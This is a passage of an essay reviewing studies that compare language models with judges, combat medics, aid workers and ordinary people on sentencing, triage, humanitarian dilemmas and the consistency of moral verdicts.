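Judges have more discretion in sentencing than in deciding questions of law, and a statute often sets only a range of sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, by Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026), compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

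Consistency has some value in sentencing. Two people who committed the same crime in the same circumstances should not get sentences of two years and ten years because they had different judges. In medicine, by contrast, a model that gives everyone the same answer may override differences in what patients want.

Closeness to the judges' average is harder to interpret, because almost any constant guess near the middle will do well. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always outputs 5 years is only one year off, even if its output reflects only the usual sentence for such crimes and not the details of this case.

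Perry and colleagues accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they argue that if the models beat the judges even by this standard, they are closer to any plausible correct answer. That would be true of a model that matched the average exactly. Overly harsh and overly lenient sentences partly cancel out, so the average can't be further from the right sentence than the judges' sentences are on average. But a model that is only near the average can fall on the side away from the right sentence. If the right sentence in the example is 10 years, the model that gives 5 is off by five years, while the judges are off by only four on average.

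Averaging also can't correct a mistake that most judges share, such as treating rape by an acquaintance too lightly. A judge far from the average may be erratic, or may have noticed something in the file that the others overlooked. And with only two cases, the comparison can't show whether a model changes its sentence for the right reasons when the facts change.

### The official story

Judges and commentators usually say that judges follow the law and do not make it, an account Posner and Saran call the "official story." According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued in an April 2026 lecture that models judge like formalists because they learn this story from judicial opinions and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind those opinions.

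The war crimes experiment shows that a judge's opinion can leave out what influenced the decision. The judges who reversed Horvat's conviction gave legal reasons. One wrote that dropping the requirement of specific direction would "open the door to strict liability for waging war". Another pointed out that Horvat had not been at the scene. The defence made both arguments for Vuković too, since the two briefs were nearly identical. Yet all seven judges who saw Vuković's case with the same precedent affirmed his conviction.

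None of the judges who reversed said that Horvat's remorse had influenced them. Only one judge mentioned it, while affirming the conviction, to point out that Horvat had done nothing to restrain the killers at the time. Someone who read only the judges' written reasons would learn much about aiding and abetting but would not guess that the two generals had fared so differently.

Judges may not know that their feelings about a litigant influenced a decision, or they may know and leave this out of their opinions. *Heart Versus Head* (2015) notes that judicial oaths require judges to put such feelings aside, which gives them good reason not to mention them. Because published opinions omit these feelings in either case, Posner and Saran doubt that further training on opinions would teach a model to consider sympathy.

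Judges' private lives provide stronger evidence that experience affects rulings even when the rulings don't mention it. In 2015 the political scientists Adam Glynn and Maya Sen published a study of how 224 judges on the US federal courts of appeals voted in about a thousand cases concerning gender, such as employment discrimination. Among judges with the same number of children, those with at least one daughter voted in a feminist direction about 7 percentage points more often than those with only sons. The difference came mostly from male judges appointed by Republican presidents.

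A child's sex is close to random, so the judges with daughters were probably much like the other judges to begin with. Comparing these two groups therefore gives better evidence that experience affects judgment than comparing judges with students, because judges and students also differ in age, career and much else. Glynn and Sen suggest that the judges learned something from their daughters about what women face. A judge who had learned this would still cite the statute and the precedents to justify his vote.

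But a model might learn some of what the official story leaves out. Opinions usually describe the parties as well as the law. If sympathetic people win more often than the law would predict, a model trained to predict text could learn that pattern from thousands of published cases, even if no judge admits to it. Posner and Saran accept that a model could learn such associations, though they don't think this would amount to learning sympathy. Models are also trained on the work of legal realists, who have written for a century about the unofficial influences on judges, and GPT-4o had learned enough of this to present the views of Fuller's less formalist judges.

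The companies' later training may matter more than the opinions. Posner and Saran also mention the possibility that safeguards make a model respect the rule of law. A company worried about discrimination has an obvious reason to train its model not to treat a Croat better than a Serb. Most models similarly did not count a patient's past drinking against her when choosing who should get a kidney. If the formalism comes from such training, GPT-4o's lack of response to Horvat is weak evidence about whether text can teach a model what judges learn on the bench.

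GPT-4o also gave different reasons from the students, though it reached similar verdicts. It cited precedent in 99 percent of its explanations, compared with 63 percent of the students' and 61 percent of the judges'. It never discussed how the ruling would affect future conduct, while 63 percent of the students did.

### Mercy or bias?

Experience may have taught the judges something the students and GPT-4o had not learned. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Over a career, a federal judge may sentence hundreds of people and come to see that a man who regrets his crime differs from one who boasts about it. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor who discussed the GPT-4o results in a legal magazine, quote Posner and Saran's argument that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would produce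 a bad outcome.

The differences between judges and students don't necessarily make judges better at judging. Judges may be better than students at running a trial or telling when a witness is lying, but worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. Practice improves intuition when people get quick, clear feedback, but a judge who frees a man because he is remorseful never finds out whether he deserved it.

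The word "mercy" also describes only half of the result. Compared with the students, the judges were 21 percentage points less likely to affirm Horvat's conviction but 16 points more likely to affirm Vuković's. They were harsher than the students toward Vuković, even though his contempt for the tribunal did not make him any more guilty of aiding the killings.

Judges usually consider remorse when deciding how long a sentence should be, and a merciful judge could have upheld Horvat's conviction while thinking 27 years too long. The judges in the experiment could not shorten the sentence, so some may have reversed the conviction because that was the only way to be lenient. Posner and Saran note another possible defence of reversing, that a judge might take Horvat's regret as a sign that he had lacked a guilty mind. That is hard to reconcile with the agreed fact that he knew about the attacks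 on civilians while he was sending supplies.

The two generals differ in more than remorse, which is a more serious problem for the mercy reading. Horvat is a Croat whose army helped forces that attacked Mostar and Ahmići. Vuković is a Serb whose army helped forces that besieged Sarajevo, a siege American judges had probably seen on the news for years. One can at least argue that the judges were being wise if they responded to remorse, but they were prejudiced if they responded to nationality. The experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell which one influenced them.

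Spamann's larger study adds to the evidence of bias. Before the judges chose a sentence, the researchers showed them a short, medium or long one as an anchor, a number that can pull a later estimate towards it. The anchors had a larger estimated effect than the precedent. A career spent meeting offenders might teach a judge to care about remorse, but it is hard to see how wisdom would lead her to give a longer sentence because she had just seen a larger number.

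Judges can, however, be less biased than the public. Kahan, Evans and colleagues, in *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, tested whether political values affect how people read statutes. They gave legal problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges were as divided as the public over issues such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, but neither their answers to the legal problems nor the lawyers' varied with their values. The public's answers did, and the students were only modestly less biased than the public.

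The phrase "situation sense" comes from the legal realist Karl Llewellyn, who used it for an experienced lawyer's trained feel for what kind of case is in front of her. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience give people some resistance to political bias, but only when they are reasoning about law. People with strong political biases might be less likely to succeed as lawyers or become judges, which would produce the same result without any learning. But students who have the training but not the practice resemble the public, which fits the view that practice matters.

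This result and the war crimes appeal together make it difficult to rank judges and students overall. Students followed the law when tempted by sympathy for a defendant but strayed from it when tempted by politics, and judges did the reverse. Judges may have more practice at resisting politics because colleagues, journalists and higher courts look for it in their rulings. Sympathy is hard to detect, since a judge who reverses Horvat's conviction can always cite specific direction as the reason.

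A judge who thinks the law is producing a bad result can also say so openly. Cynthia Norton, the judge in Norton and Rapoport's conversation, says if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". She might add a footnote explaining that she dislikes the result but is bound by a higher court, and urge that court to reconsider. A model could learn this way of disagreeing from text, because the judge writes it down. Her written reasons also let others check whether her sense of injustice is sound, which nobody could do for the judges who freed Horvat.

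On the present evidence, bias explains the war crimes results better than mercy does. It accounts for the harshness towards Vuković, the silence in the written reasons and the effect of the anchors, though neither explanation easily accounts for the absence of any sympathy effect in the car accident case. An experiment could better separate the two explanations by describing a remorseful Serb and an unrepentant Croat, adding a general about whom the file gives no personal details, and letting judges reduce the sentence without overturning the conviction. If experienced judges then upheld both convictions but shortened the sentence of whichever general was remorseful, that would look much more like mercy, and it would be worth finding out whether a model did the same.

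## Do models decide as medics and aid workers do in emergencies?

The judges who decided the generals' appeals had almost an hour and a detailed file. A medic who reaches a bombed market may have a few minutes, one bag of supplies and more casualties than she can treat. Deciding whom to treat first, and whom to leave, is called triage. Aid workers face a slower version of the same problem when there isn't enough food or medicine for everyone who needs it.

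### What a triage protocol leaves open

Emergency services train medics to follow a triage protocol rather than expecting them to work out the ethics on the spot. Under START, a common protocol, the medic quickly checks each casualty's breathing, circulation and ability to follow commands, then attaches a coloured tag.

| Tag | Condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Minor injuries, unlikely to get worse for days | Sent elsewhere |
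| Yellow | Serious injuries, but likely to stay stable for several hours | Waits |
| Red | Needs care within about an hour to survive | Treated at once |
| Black | Dead or unlikely to survive | Pain relief and comfort only |

Most of the moral judgment in START concerns who gets a black tag. On a quiet night, a hospital team would try to save a man whose pulse was failing. After a bombing, a medic following START may give him a black tag and move on, because the time he needs could save others. The protocol's designers made that choice in advance, so the medic only has to recognise the man's condition.

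She may still have to choose between two people with red tags, because START doesn't settle who goes first, even if one of them planted the bomb and the other is a friend from her unit. She may also have to decide whether to search for more casualties or stay with the one she is treating, and how much danger to accept herself. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for the wounded, which rules out some answers but doesn't help when two cases are equally urgent. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that triage decisions always reflect values that depend too much on context for a single gold standard to exist.

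### Tagging casualties by the book

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024), an early test of language models, avoided these open questions. It used 87 patient descriptions from training materials for START and its version for children. Six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had to assign each patient to one of the four categories. All except Mistral, a small model, consistently did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

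Kirch and colleagues present the cases as real ethical dilemmas with clear solutions. The solutions are clear because the START protocol already specifies what to do, so the answer key measures whether a model can apply START. A model could tag every patient correctly without judging whether it is acceptable to leave a dying man to save two others. The correct tag can also depend on the protocol. Bray (2025) describes more than 10,000 synthetic casualties, each labelled under three protocols.

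One result suggests that the test has little to do with moral reasoning. GPT-4 and two other models did significantly worse when told to follow utilitarian values, even though the researchers describe triage protocols as putting the greater good ahead of individual needs. Perhaps the instruction led the models to weigh the consequences themselves when they only needed to apply the criteria.

Closed models mostly erred by giving patients too much care, while open models more often gave too little. Kirch and colleagues consider too little care the graver mistake. That would be true in a hospital with staff to spare, but in a disaster, a medic who spends twenty minutes on a patient who could have waited may be neglecting someone who needs urgent help.

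### How bad is a missed emergency?

A triage decision combines an estimate of how ill someone is with a judgment about which mistake would be worse. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for a common use of chatbots, advising people whether to go to an emergency department.

Suppose a patient has a probability p of needing emergency care, and missing a real emergency is r times as bad as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. The expected cost of keeping the patient at home is then p × r, and the expected cost of sending them is 1 − p. Sending them is better when

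p > 1 / (1 + r)

If r is 10, anyone with more than a 9 percent chance of an emergency should go. If r is 2, the threshold is 33 percent. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 20 percent chance of an emergency can therefore give opposite advice without either making a medical error.

The researchers asked models for the probability in one query and a recommendation in another, without telling them how to weigh the two errors. They then worked out which value of r best explained the recommendations. Across 1,248 versions of the cases, the models' default values ranged from moderately to strongly cautious. They varied between models and with how much reasoning a model did before answering.

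An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only about 48 percent of clear emergencies. Yamin and colleagues argue that many of the misses came from avoiding unnecessary hospital visits. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, was good at ranking cases by urgency. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly half. This doesn't explain all the misses, because the service still missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict. The researchers also couldn't test the original service, which is no longer available.

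The main analysis left out 384 case versions in which doctors agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department. A doctor's values would matter most in these cases. To find out whether a model weighs the two errors as doctors do, researchers would need to estimate r for individual doctors in the same way. An emergency physician who has sent home a patient who later died might well have a different r from a colleague who spends her shifts in an overcrowded waiting room.

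### Giving a model one medic's priorities

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has gone further in measuring what individual medics value. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a programme to build software that makes battlefield triage decisions and shares the priorities of trusted people. Because experts disagree about hard cases, the programme measures how a particular medic decides and tries to make a model decide the same way, rather than looking for a correct answer.

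*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that relied on instructions alone. Its 62 scenarios covered six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, which is the tendency to favour patients who have behaved well. Each answer option represented a high or low level of an attribute. To make a model favour deserving patients, the researchers defined moral desert for it and described how someone who values it highly would act. They collected five answers under that instruction and five under the opposite one, then counted the first five as votes for the options chosen and the second five as votes against.

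Without instructions, the largest model, Llama 2 13B, matched the high answers 49 percent of the time and the low ones 51 percent. With the full method, it matched the level the researchers requested 83 to 86 percent of the time. The method had little effect on Falcon 7B, one of the smaller models.

The programme's later software uses the language model for a narrower task. Kitware, one of the companies involved, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the software then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which describes the method, sets targets between 0 and 1.

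Suppose a medic scores 0.8 for favouring blameless patients and 0.2 for favouring her own unit. Two casualties have equally serious injuries. One is a civilian hurt while helping others, and the other is a soldier from her unit who caused the explosion by ignoring orders. The numbers below are invented, and each option's distance is the sum of the gaps between its ratings and the medic's scores.

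| Option | Blamelessness | Own unit | Distance from this medic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the civilian first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Treat the soldier first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |

The software selects the civilian to be treated first. For a medic with the opposite scores, the distances would swap and it would select the soldier. The language model's ratings are the same in both cases. The model has to recognise that one option favours a comrade, but the medic decides how much comradeship should count.

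Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), a team in the programme, estimated in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* that an accurate profile of a medic's priorities needs 30 to 50 short scenarios. They used fewer and filled the gaps statistically. They also represented each attribute as a range of tendencies, because a medic who usually tries to save the greatest number may sometimes stay with one badly wounded patient.

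### The test on military medical staff

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report the programme's main test. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and give results for 64. They measured four attributes:

- **Merit focus** is how far a medic gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened.
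- **Affiliation focus** is how far she favours patients with closer ties to her own unit.
- **Personal safety** is how much weight she gives to her own safety when there is danger.
- **Search or stay** is how far she prefers looking for more casualties to treating those she has already found.

After answering questions that measured these attributes, participants saw decisions made by an aligned AI set to priorities like their own, an AI set to very different priorities, and an unadjusted baseline AI. They rated how much they trusted each decision-maker. When they had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time.

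Alignment had a much weaker relationship with the trust ratings. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several, so alignment accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible because some people give almost everyone high ratings and others give almost everyone low ones, which weakens the correlation. These differences don't affect a forced choice, where even a slight preference decides the answer. The preference was therefore common, at 85 percent, but may have been slight.

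People without medical experience also trust an AI more when it agrees with them. In Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 263 civilians with no triage training judged similar decisions, and alignment with the AI raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87 percent. So the medics' preference need not reflect a professional's ability to recognise good triage. They may just find it easier to trust someone who would decide as they would.

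A British trial kept any strong opinions about machines making life-and-death decisions from influencing participants' judgments. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news story from the defence ministry's laboratory, describes exercises at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Participants made decisions at a desk and then in virtual reality. They reviewed the choices of a supposed lead medic, said whether they would delegate to that person, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Two of the attributes, favouring the blameless and favouring one's own side, resembled those in the American test. The others concerned how long patients would live and how well. Dstl gave no results when it published the story in March 2026.

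### Agreement by design

Both trials tested whether people would trust an AI that agreed with them. The American trial also showed that a model can imitate a priority once someone has measured it. Neither trial tested whether a model would arrive at a medic's priorities by itself, but the American results suggest that it often wouldn't, since the adjusted AI matched its targets significantly better than the baseline on all four attributes.

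The method would work equally well with priorities that nobody should have. An AI set to the profile of a medic who always treats his friends first would do the same, and that medic would presumably be glad to delegate to it. McVay and colleagues did not try to show which medics were right, so the 85 percent is not evidence that the aligned AI made better decisions.

The profiles also come mostly from answers to written scenarios, and people can act differently when the casualties are in front of them, a possibility that the virtual-reality studies of trainee paramedics and fire commanders explored. McVay and colleagues tested this by putting people in a less restricted virtual emergency. They report that the written answers predicted whom people treated first and whom they evacuated, among other things, but they don't report how strong the link was. If it is strong, a few dozen written questions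 can capture part of how a medic behaves under pressure. The questions could still miss whatever she has learned to notice, because they were written to measure four priorities chosen in advance.

### A list of names

Aid workers generally recognise four principles (humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence), but they have nothing as precise as START. In an article for *The New Humanitarian*, Abby Stoddard describes how these principles can conflict. Israel revoked the registrations of dozens of aid organisations in Gaza because they refused to hand over personal data on their Palestinian staff. More than 500 Palestinian aid workers had been killed since the conflict began, and giving staff details to one of the warring parties could have put others at risk. But if the organisations had to leave, people in Gaza would lose half of their food assistance and 60 percent of the working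 field hospitals. When Stoddard wrote, only a court injunction was keeping them from being fully expelled.

Judged only by the number of lives saved, handing over the list would be right if the hospitals would save more people than the list would endanger. But nobody knows how many people the list would endanger, and an employer arguably has special duties to its own staff. Handing it over might also encourage the next government or militia to ask for one. Stoddard writes that whatever the organisation decides will be "the wrong call to half the people in the room".

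She advises aid workers to consult widely but leave the final judgment to a person who will answer for it. She also advises them to put the people they serve before their employer. This is hard in Gaza, where complying would keep the hospitals open and the organisation in business. Its managers therefore have reason to distrust their own arguments for complying. Her colleagues at the research group Humanitarian Outcomes developed a guide, *No Easy Choice*, that takes staff through such decisions without giving an answer. They have tested it with practitioners working in Afghanistan, Libya and Myanmar.

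Aid workers also differ in how exposed they are to the harm. For *Ethical Issues in Humanitarian Work*, Valgimigli, Côté and Drolet (2026) interviewed 15 aid workers, members of aid organisations and ethics experts. They described problems including headquarters decisions that didn't fit conditions in the field and unequal treatment of local and foreign staff. In Gaza, a foreign director might decide whether to hand over the list, but the people named on it are Palestinian, and a model's answer could match the director's without matching theirs.

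### What negotiators would not hand over

Some aid workers spend much of their time negotiating with armed groups and officials for access to people in need. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, studied 32 of these negotiators. They interviewed some about their work and had others plan two negotiations from anonymised case files, the first with ChatGPT and the second with an interface built for the study.

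The negotiators said they were guided by things that case files rarely record. One had drunk tea with a counterpart for weeks before the man trusted him enough to discuss business. Another said that gunshots during talks about whether local guards should provide security quickly changed his view of the guards. A negotiator in Japan said that advice to seek public support might work in the United States or Europe but would fail in Japan because people there don't trust nonprofits. The negotiators also checked doubtful information with colleagues and people on the ground before acting on it.

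They wanted a language model to summarise long documents, point out gaps in their information and suggest compromises they had missed, along with the risks. The study's interface did this by sorting possible outcomes according to each side's limits. Most of them didn't want the model to make recommendations. One objected to ChatGPT's lists of what to prioritise and avoid because this was "not up to the AI to decide". He might accept more risk if more lives were at stake, and less if another solution seemed likely. Others stressed that they would be responsible if the advice turned out badly.

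ChatGPT's answers gave them some grounds for this reluctance, though it could also be professional pride. In a hostage case, ChatGPT gave low priority to rescuing the kidnapped aid workers. It also tended to answer confidently without asking about missing facts. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better on both. Even with a better model, the negotiator would still have to face the hostages' families, so the objection about responsibility would remain.

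Models also have little to learn from in this field. In an earlier review, Valgimigli and colleagues found that only 19 of 84 articles on humanitarian ethics contained any empirical data. Negotiators told Ma and colleagues that they often leave sensitive conversations out of their notes, and one said that the strategies used twenty years ago had been lost, even though some of the same people and problems remained. The National's opinion article *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) adds that a system trained on past decisions may learn to treat crises as unimportant because they were neglected. It argues that people who can feel the weight of rationing aid should keep making those decisions, though it concedes that aid workers already use severity scores and spreadsheets to make them.

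### The nearest comparisons

No published study appears to have given the same humanitarian dilemmas to language models and aid workers and compared their decisions. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared 46 models with human experts, but the task was to classify information.

The closest substitute for a direct comparison is a study of homelessness in St. Louis. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) first asked eight models which of two households should get long-term housing support, with the other going to an emergency shelter. When shown only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven models favoured the household at lower risk. American homelessness services officially do the opposite and put the most vulnerable first, whereas triage often favours those who will benefit most. The prompt did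 not mention this policy, and the models' choices broadly resembled those of members of the public in an earlier study.

The researchers then used real files on more than 1,500 households to compare models with caseworkers. To protect people's privacy, they ran two small models on their own computers. The models' rankings of who was most vulnerable changed greatly from one run to the next and barely matched the official scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the main official score predicted which single adults received intensive help with an accuracy of 0.69. One model reached 0.62, slightly better than a second official score, and the other reached about 0.52. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than guessing.

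Those figures are weak evidence about today's best models, and the caseworkers' decisions depended partly on which housing was available. But the caseworkers may have known something that the scores didn't measure. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers sometimes chose less vulnerable households for intensive services, and those households benefited more from them.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests current models on a different task, advising people whose options are limited by war, displacement or discrimination. The researchers wrote 400 messages in the voices of such people, without stating the limits outright. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, and a model that doesn't infer the ban may suggest an emergency visa. People from the regions concerned recognised the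 situation in 94.5 percent of 200 sampled messages.

All 15 models scored higher for understanding the situation than for giving advice the person could use. The gap was small for the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 out of 5 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice. But it scored only 2.68 for avoiding social harm, such as punishment by the person's family or employer. Another language model did the scoring, and it assessed harm using background facts left out of the message. Without scores for experienced refugee caseworkers who saw only the same messages, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the models' lack of experience and how much from the missing facts.

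A direct comparison could use real decisions from aid organisations' files, with names and places changed, including some too recent to be in the models' training data. Researchers would give these cases to local field staff, foreign field staff, headquarters managers, people who have never done aid work, and several models. All of them would get a short account and could ask for more information before deciding, and the study would record both their questions and their decisions. In the Gaza case, an experienced worker might ask whether the authorities already had the names, or whether the staff had been consulted.

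The researchers would then change one fact at a time, such as how many hospitals would close or whether the staff had agreed to share their details. They would also measure how much the field staff agreed with one another before comparing any model with them. If field staff and newcomers responded alike, field experience would probably matter less than aid workers think. If local staff responded differently from everyone else, including their foreign colleagues, having one's own name on the list might matter more than field experience.

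## When the verdicts agree, do the reasons and the conduct agree?

A model can give the same verdict as a doctor without responding to anything that led the doctor to it. In the altered transfusion case, many models recommended overriding a refusal that the parents had never made. The same habit would have produced the textbook answer to the original case, and a study that compared only verdicts would have counted that answer as agreement.

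Most studies could not have detected this. Of the 69 papers on models' moral competence that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, all but one tested verdicts, and fewer than half also asked for reasons. According to *Position* (2026), which draws on the same survey, the studies that looked at reasons mostly checked the reasons for consistency or had people rate them. They did not test whether the reasons supported the decision.

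### Predicting a judgment and making one

Predicting moral judgments is a different task from making them. Kilov and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller, so a program that perfectly predicted their answers would often get 10 ÷ ½ wrong (it is 20), and nobody would call that program good at arithmetic. Similarly, a program asked to predict what the Chicago doctors of 1961 would do about a cancer diagnosis would be correct to answer that they would hide it, even though hiding it is a bad judgment by the standards of most doctors today.

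Prompts often leave unclear whether a model should decide well or predict what people would decide. The models that decided the 50 clinical dilemmas were told to answer as an experienced physician, which could mean either. Older models also often predicted people's judgments inaccurately. In Matthew Grizzard's study, according to Ohio State's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from the average of 940 people's ratings in 52 of 60 situations.

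A model trained by prediction could still learn good judgment, since following an ethicist's argument may help it predict how the argument continues. But on a well-known problem, it can do just as well by remembering how such arguments usually end. The two processes are easier to tell apart on unfamiliar cases, so Joshua May and his co-authors recommend questions that models have not seen before. According to UAB Reporter, one of their examples is an artificial insemination that produces a very odd family tree.

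### Finding what matters in a cluttered account

In one of the published vignettes that Kilov and colleagues used, Andriy, a doctor in a war-torn country, has enough medicine for only one of two critically ill patients. One is a child with a longer life ahead, and the other is an elderly patient who may have family depending on them. The vignette leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather, so a reader can assume that every detail in it matters.

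In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues collected answers to 12 vignettes of this kind from six models and from members of the public. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. They chose the better answer on five tasks, such as identifying the morally important features and weighing them. The analysis gives each model a score β for each task, with the human answers fixed at 0. The estimated chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one is

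1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying the important features, which means raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14, which corresponds to about 53 percent. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task.

The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories. The researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. Claude's score for identifying important features dropped to −0.35, meaning raters would prefer its answer only 41 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did worse than the human answers, while the other three models did about as well. The models struggled mostly with the earlier steps of finding what mattered and deciding how much it mattered. They had no significant disadvantage in attaching reasons to the features or in reaching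 a conclusion. Raters found professional moral philosophers' answers to these cases no better than the public's on any task.

Clutter may not explain the whole drop. The first set of vignettes could have been in the models' training text, but the second could not, so novelty may have contributed too. The models were also compared with better-than-average human answers, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case.

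Newer models look better in a later test by an overlapping team. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases. They then added irrelevant material, such as an unrelated emotional story or an old conversation about something else, and asked again. They compared the lists with software that scores how similar two items are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The lists for the original and cluttered versions of a case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A very small, older model scored near the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

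This method needs no human answers, which is why the researchers could use so many cases. But it doesn't check whether the first list was right, so a model that overlooked the same fact both times would still look stable. The average can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the clean case, but when clutter is added it drops one, such as the confusion of the old man with pneumonia. If the other nine still match at 0.86 and the closest match for the missing one is 0.61, the average is 0.835, which is within the reported range.

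Both tests also put every relevant fact into words. Like the written descriptions in the study of people who cannot feel pain, they may therefore fail to reveal a difficulty with scenes that nobody has described. For this reason, the 2026 paper limits its claim to reasoning about cases in text.

### The same case in different words

A verdict that depends on the facts of a case should stay the same when those facts are retold. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other person, both or neither. They then changed either the story or the way they asked about it.

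| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question three times) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the reader | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict, instead of after it | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions in the prompt | 22.5% |
| No list of verdicts to choose from | 55.0% |

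Trivial edits changed the verdicts no more than asking again did, which fits the low rates of change after rewording in the clinical study. Changing the point of view affected the verdicts much more. Some of that may be reasonable, because the rewriting also replaced the forum's question, whether the narrator is "the asshole", with the question of who was at fault, and someone can be at fault without being an asshole. It is harder to defend a verdict that changes because the same instructions appear in a different part of the prompt.

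The models were least stable on close cases. When a model had first blamed nobody, rewriting the story changed its verdict 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it had blamed the other person. In one close case, a man questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models switched to blaming him. His treatment of his girlfriend had not changed, though a human reader might also warm to him less after that sentence.

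The last row of the table matters most to people who use chatbots for advice, since they rarely give the model a list of verdicts. The models blamed the narrator in 38 percent of cases when choosing from a list, but in only 9 percent when answering freely, where they often offered sympathy and practical tips instead. The exact figures are uncertain because another model had to sort the free-form answers into verdicts, and two people who tried the same task agreed only moderately (kappa 0.57). Still, a multiple-choice study may make models seem much harsher than they are in ordinary use.

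Four models designed to reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1, still changed 19 percent of their verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' answers. Dolan (2025) describes a study in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* in which models answered "no" more often than "yes" even when the situation was logically identical.

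More recent models have similar trouble when they compare wrongs. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Someone who thinks A is worse than B, and B worse than C, should also think A is worse than C. Choices that go round in a circle don't fit any ranking. Each model judged six sets of wrongs, with the options presented in both orders, making 60 sets of choices in all. Of these, 36 fitted a single ranking, but reversing the order of the options changed the outcome in 26 of the 30 pairs of sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in three of its six pairs, while three other models never gave the same result in both orders. The researchers ran all five models without extended reasoning, which may have made them less consistent.

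When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across all the sets, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same ranking. They ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people had in an earlier study. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A model can therefore agree with people on average and still judge particular cases inconsistently, including those of individual patients or defendants.

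### Knowing the considerations and using them

Some researchers doubt that models reason badly about morality. The MoReBench benchmark scores models' answers to moral dilemmas against moral philosophers' checklists of points a good analysis should cover. Leading models covered about 60 to 75 percent of these points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these scores underestimate the models, since a good answer need not mention everything that might matter. No philosopher has answered the same questions for comparison, so nobody knows whether 70 percent is a poor score.

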